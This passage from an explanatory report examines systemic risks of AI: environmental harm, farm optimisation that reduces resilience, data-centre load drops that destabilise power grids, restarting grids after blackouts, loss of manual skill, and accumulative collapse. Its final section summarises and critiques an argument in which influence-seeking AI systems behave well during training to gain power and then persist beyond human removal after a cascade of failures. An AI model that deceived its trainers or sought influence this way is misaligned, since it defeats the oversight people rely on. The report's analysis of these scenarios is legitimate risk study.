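| Structural conditions | The setting in which companies develop AI | Power in the hands of a few firms, weak regulation, pressure for quick profits, secrecy |
| Amplification mechanisms | The ways harm grows and spreads | Rebound effects, dependence on past choices, conflicting goals |
| Manifested impacts | The damage people can observe | Depleted resources, toxic pollution, lost local knowledge, weaker ecosystems |

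The structural conditions reinforce each other. A few powerful firms can lobby against environmental rules, weak rules let polluting firms undercut cleaner ones, and competition gives every firm a reason to hide its environmental footprint. Schön and colleagues cite the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, which weakened environmental requirements proposed by the European Parliament. They also describe a "cognitive buffer", meaning that the people who decide how to use AI, mostly in rich countries, seldom live near the mines, factories and waste dumps where the harm occurs.

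According to one recycling expert, some customers buy sorting robots if the machines will pay for themselves in about two years, without considering the environmental benefits. The robots may still reduce waste, but only where doing so also saves money.

The assessment recommends that developers carry out life-cycle and systemic risk assessments before releasing a model, and that independent bodies verify companies' environmental claims. It also calls for precautionary global rules and for public participation in decisions about AI.

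This work is more useful for identifying risks than for measuring how much harm AI does. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that one author selected the literature, that non-English works may be missing, and that six interviews cannot show how common a problem is. They also chose to study risks rather than benefits. Many of the conditions they list, such as lobbying and pressure for quick profits, apply to other industries as well. Their best argument that AI is different is that a few models and datasets now underlie products in many sectors, so the same flaw could harm the environment in several sectors at once.

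### Farms, forests and water

*Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) reviews the use of AI in farming, forestry and the extraction of marine resources. It identifies four kinds of risk: biased algorithms, unequal access to the benefits, failures that spread, and gains in efficiency that reduce resilience. The last is the clearest example of an incomplete objective because, unlike yield, the ability to survive a drought or a new disease is hard to measure or sell.

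Suppose a region can grow two kinds of wheat. Variety A yields 8 tonnes per hectare and variety B yields 7.5. Each year, each variety has a 5% chance of losing its whole crop to a disease that does not affect the other.

| Planting | Average yield, tonnes per hectare | Chance of losing the whole harvest in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All A | 7.60 | 5% |
| Half A, half B | 7.36 | 0.25% |

Software that maximises average yield will recommend crop A for every field, although mixed planting would reduce the average harvest by only about 3% and make a total loss twenty times less likely. Crop A may well be the right choice for a single farmer with insurance, but if thousands of farmers follow the same advice, their harvests could all fail from the same cause.

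People have made this mistake without AI. In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop. Seed companies had bred most of the country's maize with a trait that made seed cheaper to produce but also happened to make the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. The National Academy of Sciences examined the episode in *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972). Most of the crop survived and breeders soon supplied resistant seed, so the United States did not go hungry.

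Foresters may have to live with a bad planting choice for half a century, whereas farmers can change crops the next year. German foresters planted spruce widely because it grows fast and sells well, including in places too warm and dry for it. The German Aerospace Center estimated from satellite images that the country lost about 5% of its forest area between January 2018 and April 2021, as drought and bark beetles killed huge numbers of trees. AI had no part in this, but software that recommended trees by expected timber revenue could lead foresters in other countries to make the same mistake.

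Tzachor, Devare and colleagues (2022) warn in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Agriculture Requires Systemic Understanding of Risks and Externalities* that models built to maximise yields could harm land and water. A model optimised only for this year's harvest may recommend so much fertiliser and pesticide that they pollute rivers and degrade the soil. Tzachor and colleagues suggest involving ecologists in the design of such systems and testing them first in digital sandboxes, where mistakes cannot hurt a real farm.

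Using water more efficiently on a farm can leave less for everyone else. Suppose a farmer takes 100 units from a river. The crops use 60, and the other 40 seep back into the river for people downstream. The farmer then installs an AI-guided irrigation system that delivers 90% of the water to the crops, and plants more land because the water now goes further. If the farmer still takes 100 units, the crops use 90 and only 10 return, so people downstream lose 30 units. Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018) described this problem in *The Paradox of Irrigation Efficiency* and found that more efficient irrigation rarely reduces water consumption. A legal limit on how much water crops may use, rather than on how much a farmer may take, would prevent this.

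Galaz, Tzachor and their colleagues identify ways AI could do harm but do not measure how often it has. A bad harvest in one country would usually be a local or national problem, because other countries could sell it food. For a global catastrophe, similar software would have to steer farmers in several of the main grain-exporting countries towards the same vulnerable crops, a disease or drought would have to strike those crops in the same season, and world grain stocks would have to be too low to cover the loss. Countries that banned exports to protect their own people would make the shortage worse for everyone who depends on imports.

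## How AI can destabilise power grids

Data centres can disturb a power grid within seconds, whereas they affect the climate over decades. AI can destabilise a grid through its data centres' electricity demand (load) or as a controller that helps run the grid. Nearly all the documented problems so far come from load.

### Why supply must match demand every second

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. The heavy spinning parts of the generators absorb brief mismatches. They speed up when demand suddenly falls and slow down when it exceeds supply. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. Until control systems react, frequency changes at this rate:

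Hz per second = normal frequency × imbalance / (2 × energy stored in the spinning generators)

Suppose the generators on a 60 Hz grid store a million megawatt-seconds of energy, and customers using 4,000 megawatts (MW) suddenly disconnect. Frequency rises by 60 × 4,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.12 Hz every second. If the generators stored a quarter as much energy, it would rise four times as fast. Power stations disconnect automatically if frequency moves too far from 60 Hz, because running at the wrong speed can damage their turbines. When power is already short, each station that disconnects makes the shortage worse.

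Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place. It drops along a heavily loaded line, so operators raise it with devices called capacitor banks. If large customers disconnect, the line carries less current while the capacitors keep raising the voltage. Equipment that cannot tolerate the high voltage then disconnects too.

### The Northern Virginia event of July 2024

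On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared from the grid in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, reconstructed the event in NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*:

1. At about 7 pm, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds.
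2. Many short circuits clear by themselves, so automatic switches kept reconnecting the line to test it. This one was permanent, and the attempts brought the total to six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second.
3. Data centres switched to batteries during the dips. Many also had a system that counted dips and typically moved the site to backup power after three in one minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once.
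4. With too little demand, frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 7% above its nominal level.
5. Operators switched off capacitor banks to lower the voltage. Frequency settled in about four minutes, but the data centres that had counted three dips stayed off the grid for hours, because staff had to reconnect them by hand.

The protection systems on the line and at the data centres both worked as designed. Repeated reconnection usually restores a line quickly, and repeated dips are a reasonable sign of a coming power cut. The two systems together produced a common-mode failure, because many sites had similar settings and reacted to the same dips.

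NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level, but that grid operators had not anticipated the loss of demand. They had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but had no comparable experience of losing so much demand.

### A larger event two years later

In February 2025, about 40 data centres using about 1,500 MW disconnected from the PJM Interconnection grid after a power line failed, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. The grid serves 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. A senior manager at PJM said the event had caused concern but no emergency. He worried about what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 MW disconnected.

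On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of load switched to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called it the largest such transfer that the grid operator PJM had experienced. In its preliminary findings, Dominion Energy, the local utility, blamed badly tightened bolts, which apparently let a fitting overheat until a conductor pulled free. Automatic switches reconnected the faulty line several times, as in 2024.

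The demand disappeared in two waves. According to PJM, data centres using 2,970 MW dropped off the grid first, which raised the voltage, and the high voltage then caused another 1,099 MW to drop off. The first wave was a common-mode failure like the one in 2024, and the second was a small cascade. The exact timing is uncertain because Dominion placed the second wave at 07:57:40, but PJM's measurements show almost the entire fall in demand by 07:56:45.

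Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. PJM told power stations to produce less and corrected the imbalance within nine minutes; the limit was 30. Equipment and operators brought the voltage down, and the data centres returned within half an hour. McLaughlin reported flickering lights in Northern Virginia homes and strange noises from air conditioners and refrigerators.

The consultancy Uptime Institute called the event a near miss in *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026). PJM said in August that the event had not significantly affected reliability, but in November it said that such transfers had "posed serious threats" to the grid (PJM, 2026). By then it was asking regulators for new rules, which gave it a reason to stress the danger. Both statements could still be accurate, since an event can threaten a grid without damaging it.

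These figures allow a rough estimate of how much load would have to disconnect at once before power stations might disconnect too. If frequency was at 60 Hz before each event, it rose by 0.031 Hz per 1,000 MW of load lost in 2024 and by 0.024 Hz in 2026. US standards generally require power stations on the eastern grid to stay connected up to 60.5 Hz. At those rates, frequency would reach 60.5 Hz if between 16,000 and 21,000 MW of load disconnected at once. PJM now serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and expects up to 30,000 MW more by 2030, so that much load may soon exist. But those sites are spread over 13 states, and a short circuit lowers voltage most in the surrounding area.

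Voltage could cause trouble much sooner, because a few thousand megawatts can make a big difference to one district. POWER Magazine also points out that power stations already running at their minimum output cannot go any lower. The same loss would therefore be harder to manage on a mild night than on a summer morning.

NERC did not work out how much of the lost load was running AI, so AI's contribution to these events is unknown. AI is, however, the main reason for the rapid growth in data-centre demand.

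### What NERC and the regulators did

In a September 2025 alert, NERC described several unexpected losses of more than 1,000 MW, most of them in 2024 or 2025. It asked grid companies how they were managing the risk and found that most lacked adequate procedures. In May 2026 it issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). According to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, this was only the third such alert in NERC's 58 years.

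The alert lists seven actions that grid companies should take, including collecting data centres' protection settings, studying which faults could make many sites disconnect at the same time, and installing recorders to capture what happens when they do. Companies had to report their progress, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to act.

Six days before the July 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards by the end of the year, as POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reported. The first standards will not cover ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. NERC expects to add it in 2027. A draft NERC paper recommends starting from rules already adopted in Texas, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

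*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that PJM and NERC sent FERC separate proposals in November. PJM's proposal would require new computing sites of at least 50 MW to stay connected during grid disturbances from January 2027, and would give existing sites a year to comply.

A PJM manager complained that the data centres were "disconnecting too early". Their owners have little reason to wait, because they pay for any damage to their computers while everyone on the grid shares the cost of instability. The protection settings are therefore designed to protect the computers, without accounting for the grid's stability. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar farms, which used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

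Besides staying connected during a fault, data centres need to restore their demand at a safe speed afterwards. ESIG, an association of grid specialists, warns that if demand stays low, lines could overload, outages could cascade or voltage could collapse. Restoring demand too quickly is also dangerous, because power stations need time to increase their output. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC therefore recommended agreeing in advance how fast large customers may reconnect.

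### Why AI training makes demand swing

Training an AI model can make thousands of chips raise and lower their power use together, because they all calculate for a moment, wait while they exchange results, and then calculate again. Household demand, by contrast, is fairly smooth because millions of people switch appliances on and off at different times.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that each use 1 kilowatt while calculating and 0.4 kilowatts while waiting. If they all pause together, demand drops by 60 megawatts. If each chip spent half its time waiting but paused independently, total demand would typically vary by only about 0.1 megawatts (0.3 kilowatts × √100,000).

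*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that while Meta was training Llama 3, tens of thousands of chips could change their power use at the same time, making the data centre's demand swing by tens of megawatts. This could happen when Meta saved a copy of the model, or when it started or stopped the whole training job.

Steel mills can also change their demand abruptly, but Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* says that large computing sites differ from traditional industry because their demand ramps up and down repeatedly and varies rapidly within a minute. Another difference is their backup systems, which EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* notes can remove or restore demand faster than planning models may be able to represent.

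Repeated changes in demand matter because a grid has natural rhythms. Generators in one region can swing slightly against those in another, often once every few seconds. If a training job's demand rises and falls at the same rate, even modest oscillations can build up, just as small, well-timed pushes move a playground swing higher. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reported significant oscillations that developed within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses".

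ESIG (2026) documented disturbances in which large electronic loads either set off instability or made recovery harder. None of them caused a widespread blackout.

Engineers know several ways to smooth the demand. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, examines batteries, limits built into the chips, and software that gives idle chips extra work. The extra work wastes energy and batteries cost money, so data centre operators might not use either unless the grid company requires it.

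### What machine learning does in control rooms

Grid operators mainly use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. These forecasts affect how many power stations operators keep ready, so a bad forecast can leave the grid short of spare capacity. Conventional automation still handles the fastest responses. Relays disconnect faulty lines by fixed rules, and control software adjusts power stations every few seconds to hold frequency steady.

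Newer systems mostly advise staff. In July 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator was about to test Genie, a generative AI program that reads reports about equipment out of service and analyses how the grid could be affected. Staff would still make the decisions.

AI systems that choose grid actions themselves have mostly run in simulations. RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, organised a series of competitions in which AI agents managed a simulated grid by switching equipment and adjusting power stations. In one 2020 contest, an opponent repeatedly disconnected power lines. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot et al., 2021) reported that the best agents kept the grid running through many of the test scenarios, but not all. This is promising for a tool that assists human operators, but a real grid requires much greater reliability.

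Any system that learns from past records has difficulty with rare conditions. A 70-hour emergency makes up only 0.08% of ten years of hourly data, so a forecast that is wrong by 10% throughout the emergency adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the average error. A developer who chose the model with the lowest average error might not notice the problem. A controller trained on PJM's history before July 2026 would have had no example of data centres cutting their demand by much more than 1,500 MW.

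Conventional forecasts have the same weakness. Before the winter of 2020–21, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecast that demand would peak at about 67,200 MW in its extreme scenario. It later estimated that demand would have reached about 76,800 MW in February 2021 if there had been enough power. An AI model trained on the same mild winters would probably have made a similar mistake.

Writers have also imagined AI controllers doing direct harm. An opinion article in HSToday suggests that a system told to secure power for several cities might divert it from other places. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that recommends an unsafe switching action to a tired operator, who accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. In this scenario an attacker has tampered with the assistant's sources, but an outdated manual could also mislead it. Both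 scenarios are conjecture, but the second suggests that adding a human approver may not help much if that person lacks the time or information to disagree.

### What large blackouts have done

AI did not cause any of the three blackouts below, but they show how much harm a grid failure can do.

| Event | Customers affected | Longest cuts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US and Ontario, August 2003 | About 50 million people | Up to four days in parts of the US | About 90 more than expected in New York City |
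| Texas, February 2021 | More than 4.5 million homes and businesses | Several days | 246 from the whole storm, by the state's count |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Almost everyone on the mainland | Less than a day for most | A handful reported |

The 2003 North American blackout shows what can happen when people trust a monitoring system that has failed. Alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working soon after 2 pm on 14 August because of a programming error. Over the next hour and a half, three important power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Other companies phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and did not realise how serious the problem was. Just after 4 pm another line failed, and failures cascaded across eight states and Ontario within minutes. A joint US–Canadian task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand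 around Cleveland and Akron shortly before that line failed could have prevented the blackout.

An AI assistant that stopped giving warnings could mislead operators in the same way, especially if they had come to rely on it. It would be safer to have a separate, simpler system check that the alarms still work.

In Texas, severe cold froze power stations and gas equipment just as people needed more heating. In the early hours of 15 February 2021, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more power stations could have disconnected automatically, and the whole grid might have collapsed. The grid operator, ERCOT, prevented this by ordering utilities to cut off customers. Some of those customers were gas facilities that supplied power stations, so the cuts made the shortage worse. Although the grid never collapsed, many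 people died because the cuts lasted for days in freezing weather.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 is the closest comparison to the data-centre events, because the main problem was high voltage. Operators had calmed two rounds of oscillations in the European grid, but their measures also raised the voltage in Spain. Generators in the south then began to disconnect. Some had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their loss pushed it higher and caused more generators to disconnect. The system collapsed within about half a minute of the first large disconnection. Experts from Europe's grid operators described it as the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

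Data centres in Virginia disconnected after a voltage disturbance, which left the grid with too much power. A larger loss of demand could raise the voltage enough to disconnect power stations too, and the grid might then swing from surplus to shortage before operators could respond. This hasn't happened, and PJM, the regional grid that includes Virginia, has connections to large neighbours that give it more support than Spain and Portugal had in their 2025 blackout.

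Even a collapse of the entire eastern US grid would leave other continents with power. A global catastrophe would require many separate grids to fail at around the same time, perhaps because they all relied on the same faulty control software, and to stay down for a long time.

### When a power cut stops AI-run services

A grid failure can also spread to services that AI runs. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets, some of them at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out, and added to the congestion. Waymo confirmed the problem and suspended its service.

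Waymo said it had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut produced so many requests at once that staff answered late, and the waiting cars blocked traffic.

A power cut can quickly overwhelm the staff who answer requests from cars, even if they normally have plenty of spare capacity. For example, if staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive 10, a power cut that raises the number to 90 adds 30 requests a minute to the backlog. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits ten minutes for an answer.

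In this documented incident, AI made a power cut more disruptive, though the harm was local. A similar failure would be more serious in a city where most vehicles depended on the same remote staff, because stalled cars could block ambulances and crews trying to restore power. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

### Could data centres and AI make grids safer?

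Data centres can help a grid by using less power when its operators ask. Some AI work, such as training, can wait a few hours, and many sites have their own generators. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that US grids could accommodate 76,000 MW of new demand without expanding their peak capacity if those customers cut back by an average of 0.25% of their maximum annual consumption. The estimate did not account for transmission limits, so the practical figure is probably lower.

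In a small field test in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025, Emerald AI's software cut the power use of a cluster of 256 chips by 25% for three hours while keeping the most urgent jobs running.

PJM needs such flexibility because it is short of power stations. It failed to secure about 6,800 MW of the capacity it wanted for 2028–29. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reported a proposal that, during a shortage, new data centres that had not arranged their own supply would be cut off before households. PJM cannot disconnect individual sites, so it would depend on utilities and state governments to do so. Google is paying for a scheme that will combine up to 100 MW of resources in homes and businesses (T&D World, *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments*), about 1.5% of the shortfall.

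This kind of flexibility prevents shortages but does not by itself solve the Virginia problem. A data centre that switches to its own generators over half an hour, at PJM's request, frees power for other customers, but one that switches in a fraction of a second without warning destabilises the grid. The same equipment does both, so much depends on its settings and on whether the grid operator knows them.

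AI could also help operators by spotting unusual patterns and testing possible responses faster than people can. In 2003, a tool that compared FirstEnergy's silent alarms with measurements from its lines might have revealed the problem an hour before the cascade. In Virginia, however, most of the demand disappeared before anyone could have read a recommendation. A good model would have been most useful there months earlier, when it could have helped engineers find and change the dangerous combination of settings.

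## How disruption could become permanent

The harm an outage does depends on how long it lasts, how large an area it covers and whether people still have the means to repair it. Hurricane Isaias cut power to about 950,000 customers in the southeastern United States in October 2026. *160K customers without power in Southeastern US* (Walton, 2026) reports that about 160,000 still had none as the recovery entered its third day. After Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, crews took about eleven months to reconnect almost everyone.

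The longer a power outage lasts, the more backup supplies run out. Batteries at telephone masts last for hours, hospital generators often have fuel for a day or more, and shops hold a few days' food. A wider outage is harder to recover from because fewer places still have power and can send crews, equipment and supplies. But an outage could go on indefinitely only if people also lost the means of repair, such as spare parts, communications or the knowledge of how the equipment works.

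### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems normally draw it from the grid. After a complete collapse, engineers have to carry out a black start:

1. A station that can start by itself, often a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine with its own diesel generator, begins to produce power.
2. Engineers use that power to energise a line to a larger station, which then starts too.
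3. They reconnect customers in small blocks, so that demand never outruns supply.
4. They build up several separate islands of working grid and join them once their frequencies and voltages match.

The third step gets harder the longer the power has been off, because every heater and refrigerator starts at once when it returns. Engineers often limit each block to about 5% of the generating capacity already running. A 100-megawatt station could then take on 5 megawatts at a time, but a district that normally uses 5 megawatts might briefly draw 10. If engineers misjudge the load, the island can collapse and they have to begin again. Cuba's grid collapsed several times within a few days in October 2024 while engineers were trying to restart it. It failed completely again on 19 September 2026, according to UA.News' *A blackout occurred in Israel due to a short circuit* (2026).

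Restarting a grid is much easier when a neighbouring grid is still working. Connections to France and Morocco helped Spain restore its grid overnight in April 2025. The grid that serves the eastern United States has never collapsed completely, so nobody has tested a restart on that scale. The power stations that are supposed to start first can also fail in the same event. In the Texas storm of February 2021, more than half of the state's designated black-start units had trouble at some point.

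Restarting a grid also involves circular dependence, where two services each need the other to recover. Grid engineers need communications to coordinate switching, and communications networks need electricity once their batteries run down. Diesel generators can supply power in the meantime, but the lorries that deliver the diesel need fuel from pumps that run on electricity. Nuclear plants make a restart harder because they need outside power for safety even when they produce none. The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine has generated no electricity since September 2022. When it lost its outside supply on 8 November 2026, for the 27th time since the full-scale war began, it had to run essential systems on emergency diesel generators, according to UA.News' *External power supply has been restored at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2026).

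A society may have equipment and experts but be unable to get them where they are needed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failed communications delay repairs, and that the delay can prolong the communications failure.

Restoring a power grid does not restore the plants connected to it, a lesson POWER Magazine's *The Blackout Behind the Blackout* (2026) drew from outages in Sarnia, an industrial city in Ontario. The same is true of software. After the Microsoft outage of November 2026, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payments closed over the weekend while staff checked its systems, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*. The column warns that an AI agent might instead retry every unfinished task when its connection returned, which would be more dangerous. A hospital's purchasing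 agent could order the same medicines twice because it had no record that the first order went through. After a wide outage, many such agents might flood suppliers with duplicate orders just when stocks were low.

### When repairs depend on what is broken

A simple model shows how circular dependence could turn a long outage into a permanent one. Let W be the share of a region's services that work. Repair crews need both electricity and communications, so their speed is proportional to W × W. At full speed, they would take an average of one month to repair each broken service. Working services fail at a monthly rate f. W therefore changes at this rate:

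change in W per month = W² × (1 − W) − f × W

Here, 1 − W is the share of services waiting for repair. The region has a normal level of working services, at which repairs balance failures, and a lower threshold, below which failures outpace repairs until nothing works.

| Monthly failure rate, f | Normal share of services working | Threshold for recovery | Loss that would cause collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
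| 0.09 | 90% | 10% | More than 80 percentage points |
| 0.16 | 80% | 20% | More than 60 |
| 0.21 | 70% | 30% | More than 40 |
| 0.24 | 60% | 40% | More than 20 |

The region can recover even from a total loss if it has a fallback that needs neither electricity nor communications. Suppose f is 0.16 and a few crews with hand tools and paper plans can always work at 1% of full speed. The region then takes about six years to get half its services back. If those crews can work at 5% of full speed, it takes less than eleven months.

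The numbers are invented, and the failure rates are far worse than those of real infrastructure. The model also leaves out help from other regions, which would have the same effect as the manual crews. But it suggests that whether a disruption becomes permanent depends less on the size of the initial failure than on the survival of some independent means of repair.

### Weeks without electricity

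In *What Happens During a Blackout* (2011), by Thomas Petermann, Harald Bradke and colleagues, the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment examined what would happen if several German states lost power for at least two weeks.

- Water pumps and treatment plants fail wherever they have no emergency power. People cannot flush toilets, so disease becomes more likely, and firefighters run short of water.
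- Shops run out of food within days, and deliveries are difficult without fuel. On farms, animals suffer without ventilation, water and milking machines.
- Hospitals struggle after about 24 hours. By the end of the first week, medical care largely breaks down unless help arrives from outside.

Petermann and colleagues concluded that such a blackout would amount to a national disaster. They based this on how each service works and what reserves it holds, because Germany had never had a blackout like it.

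Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018). In the three months or so after the storm, the average household spent 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. Relatives attributed about a third of the deaths in the surveyed households to delayed or interrupted medical care. The official estimate for the whole island is 2,975 extra deaths over about five months, or roughly 0.1% of the population. This was a national disaster by the standard used here, but far from the collapse of a society. The storm caused some of the deaths directly, and the mainland sent food, fuel and crews, help that would not be available in a worldwide failure.

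A much higher estimate, that 90% of Americans would die within a year, circulates in discussions of grid failure. It appeared in a novel, and in 2008 William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attacks, told Congress it was in the correct range. He reasoned that a rural economy without modern infrastructure might support about 30 million Americans. The estimate assumes that nobody repairs much or sends help for a year, so it is closer to a guess about permanent loss of the grid than a forecast for a long blackout.

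In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how harvests would change if farmers worldwide lost access to new fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Yields of the main crops would be 15% to 37% lower in the first year, while stocks lasted, and 35% to 48% lower after that. The losses would be much smaller in most of Africa, where farmers use less of these supplies. Cuts that deep could kill an enormous number of people, especially if nobody could move food to cities, but more than half of the harvest would remain.

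### Automation and the loss of manual skill

People can fall back on manual work only if enough of them know how to do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation erodes that skill. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal.

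Bainbridge noticed that the early automated plants depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. If 4% of a utility's experienced staff leave each year and nobody new learns to work manually, half of the staff who can do so will be gone after 17 years, and the utility may not notice the loss until the automation fails.

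Recent measurements support parts of her argument. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the tool, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only the three months before and the three months after the tool's introduction and did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

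AI can also hinder people from learning new skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who did not. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. The study used a single short task and did not test whether people lose skills they already have.

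Without practice, some skills fade more slowly than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they had rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next. Restarting a power grid depends heavily on that kind of thinking, and most operators will never restart one outside a simulator.

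Manual skill made a large difference in Ukraine in December 2015, when attackers took over the control systems of three electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, switched the equipment by hand and restored power within hours. A company with remotely controlled substations and few field staff would have found this much harder. The attack was deliberate, but the same skills would help after a software fault.

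### Could small harms add up to a collapse?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any single decisive event. The argument, which Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the accumulative hypothesis, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI causes many disruptions that are serious but not existential, such as manipulation, insecurity, lost trust and mass unemployment.
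2. These disruptions interact and gradually reduce society's ability to recover.
3. Once society is weak enough, a modest shock can set off failures that spread across its economic, political and military systems.
4. The resulting collapse is beyond recovery.
5. Therefore, harms that look too small to threaten humanity could together cause an existential catastrophe.

In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, an AI-driven cyberattack follows years of such damage and cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrust keeps governments from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The attack is hostile, so the scenario is not wholly unplanned, but a faulty update to the software that runs the grids could be the trigger instead.

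The repair model shows how the first three premises could hold. As f rises from 0.09 to 0.24, the share of services that normally work falls only from 90% to 60%, but the loss needed to cause collapse shrinks from 80 percentage points to 20. People might find this decline tolerable and not notice how little margin was left. However, damage does not always accumulate, because a blackout can also lead a country to buy generators and train crews, which would lower f or add an independent means of repair.

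The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but not to expect it to last forever. The pandemic reached almost every country, yet the world economy was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic. Interconnection can also speed recovery by letting countries share vaccines, parts and expertise.

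Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the hypothesis needs testing with simulations and better monitoring. Recovery time would be one useful sign, because in the repair model a region close to its threshold takes longer to recover from even a small setback. If similar outages took longer to repair each decade, despite similar equipment and staffing, that would support the second premise.

### Correlated automation failure

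The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a more sudden breakdown. (The post also describes a slower loss of control to systems that optimise whatever is easy to measure.) The argument for the sudden version can be set out like this:

1. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence, because behaving well during training is a good way to gain it.
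2. Society hands over so much work to automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together.
3. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave as intended, since they care more about who holds power after a breakdown than about pleasing their users.
4. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes some systems into conditions they never met in training. Their failures push other systems into unfamiliar conditions, and frightened people make mistakes too.
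5. Therefore, a local shock could grow into a catastrophe from which people could not recover.

This argument depends largely on influence-seeking. Christiano writes that the key difference from a normal accident is that powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and people probably cannot get rid of them. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that the post's wording hid how violent this would be, because such systems would end up controlling military force. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the story. The scenario may still count as unplanned if the systems seek influence and harm people only as a side effect, but it is a borderline case.

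Without the first and third premises, the argument describes an ordinary accident in a highly automated society. The cascade could still happen, but the claim that people could never recover would hold only if they had lost the ability to work without the machines. Christiano thinks unaided people would struggle to withstand such a failure unless they had made a large and expensive effort to depend less on automation. That is plausible for a single city but less so for the whole world, unless every country had automated to the same degree.

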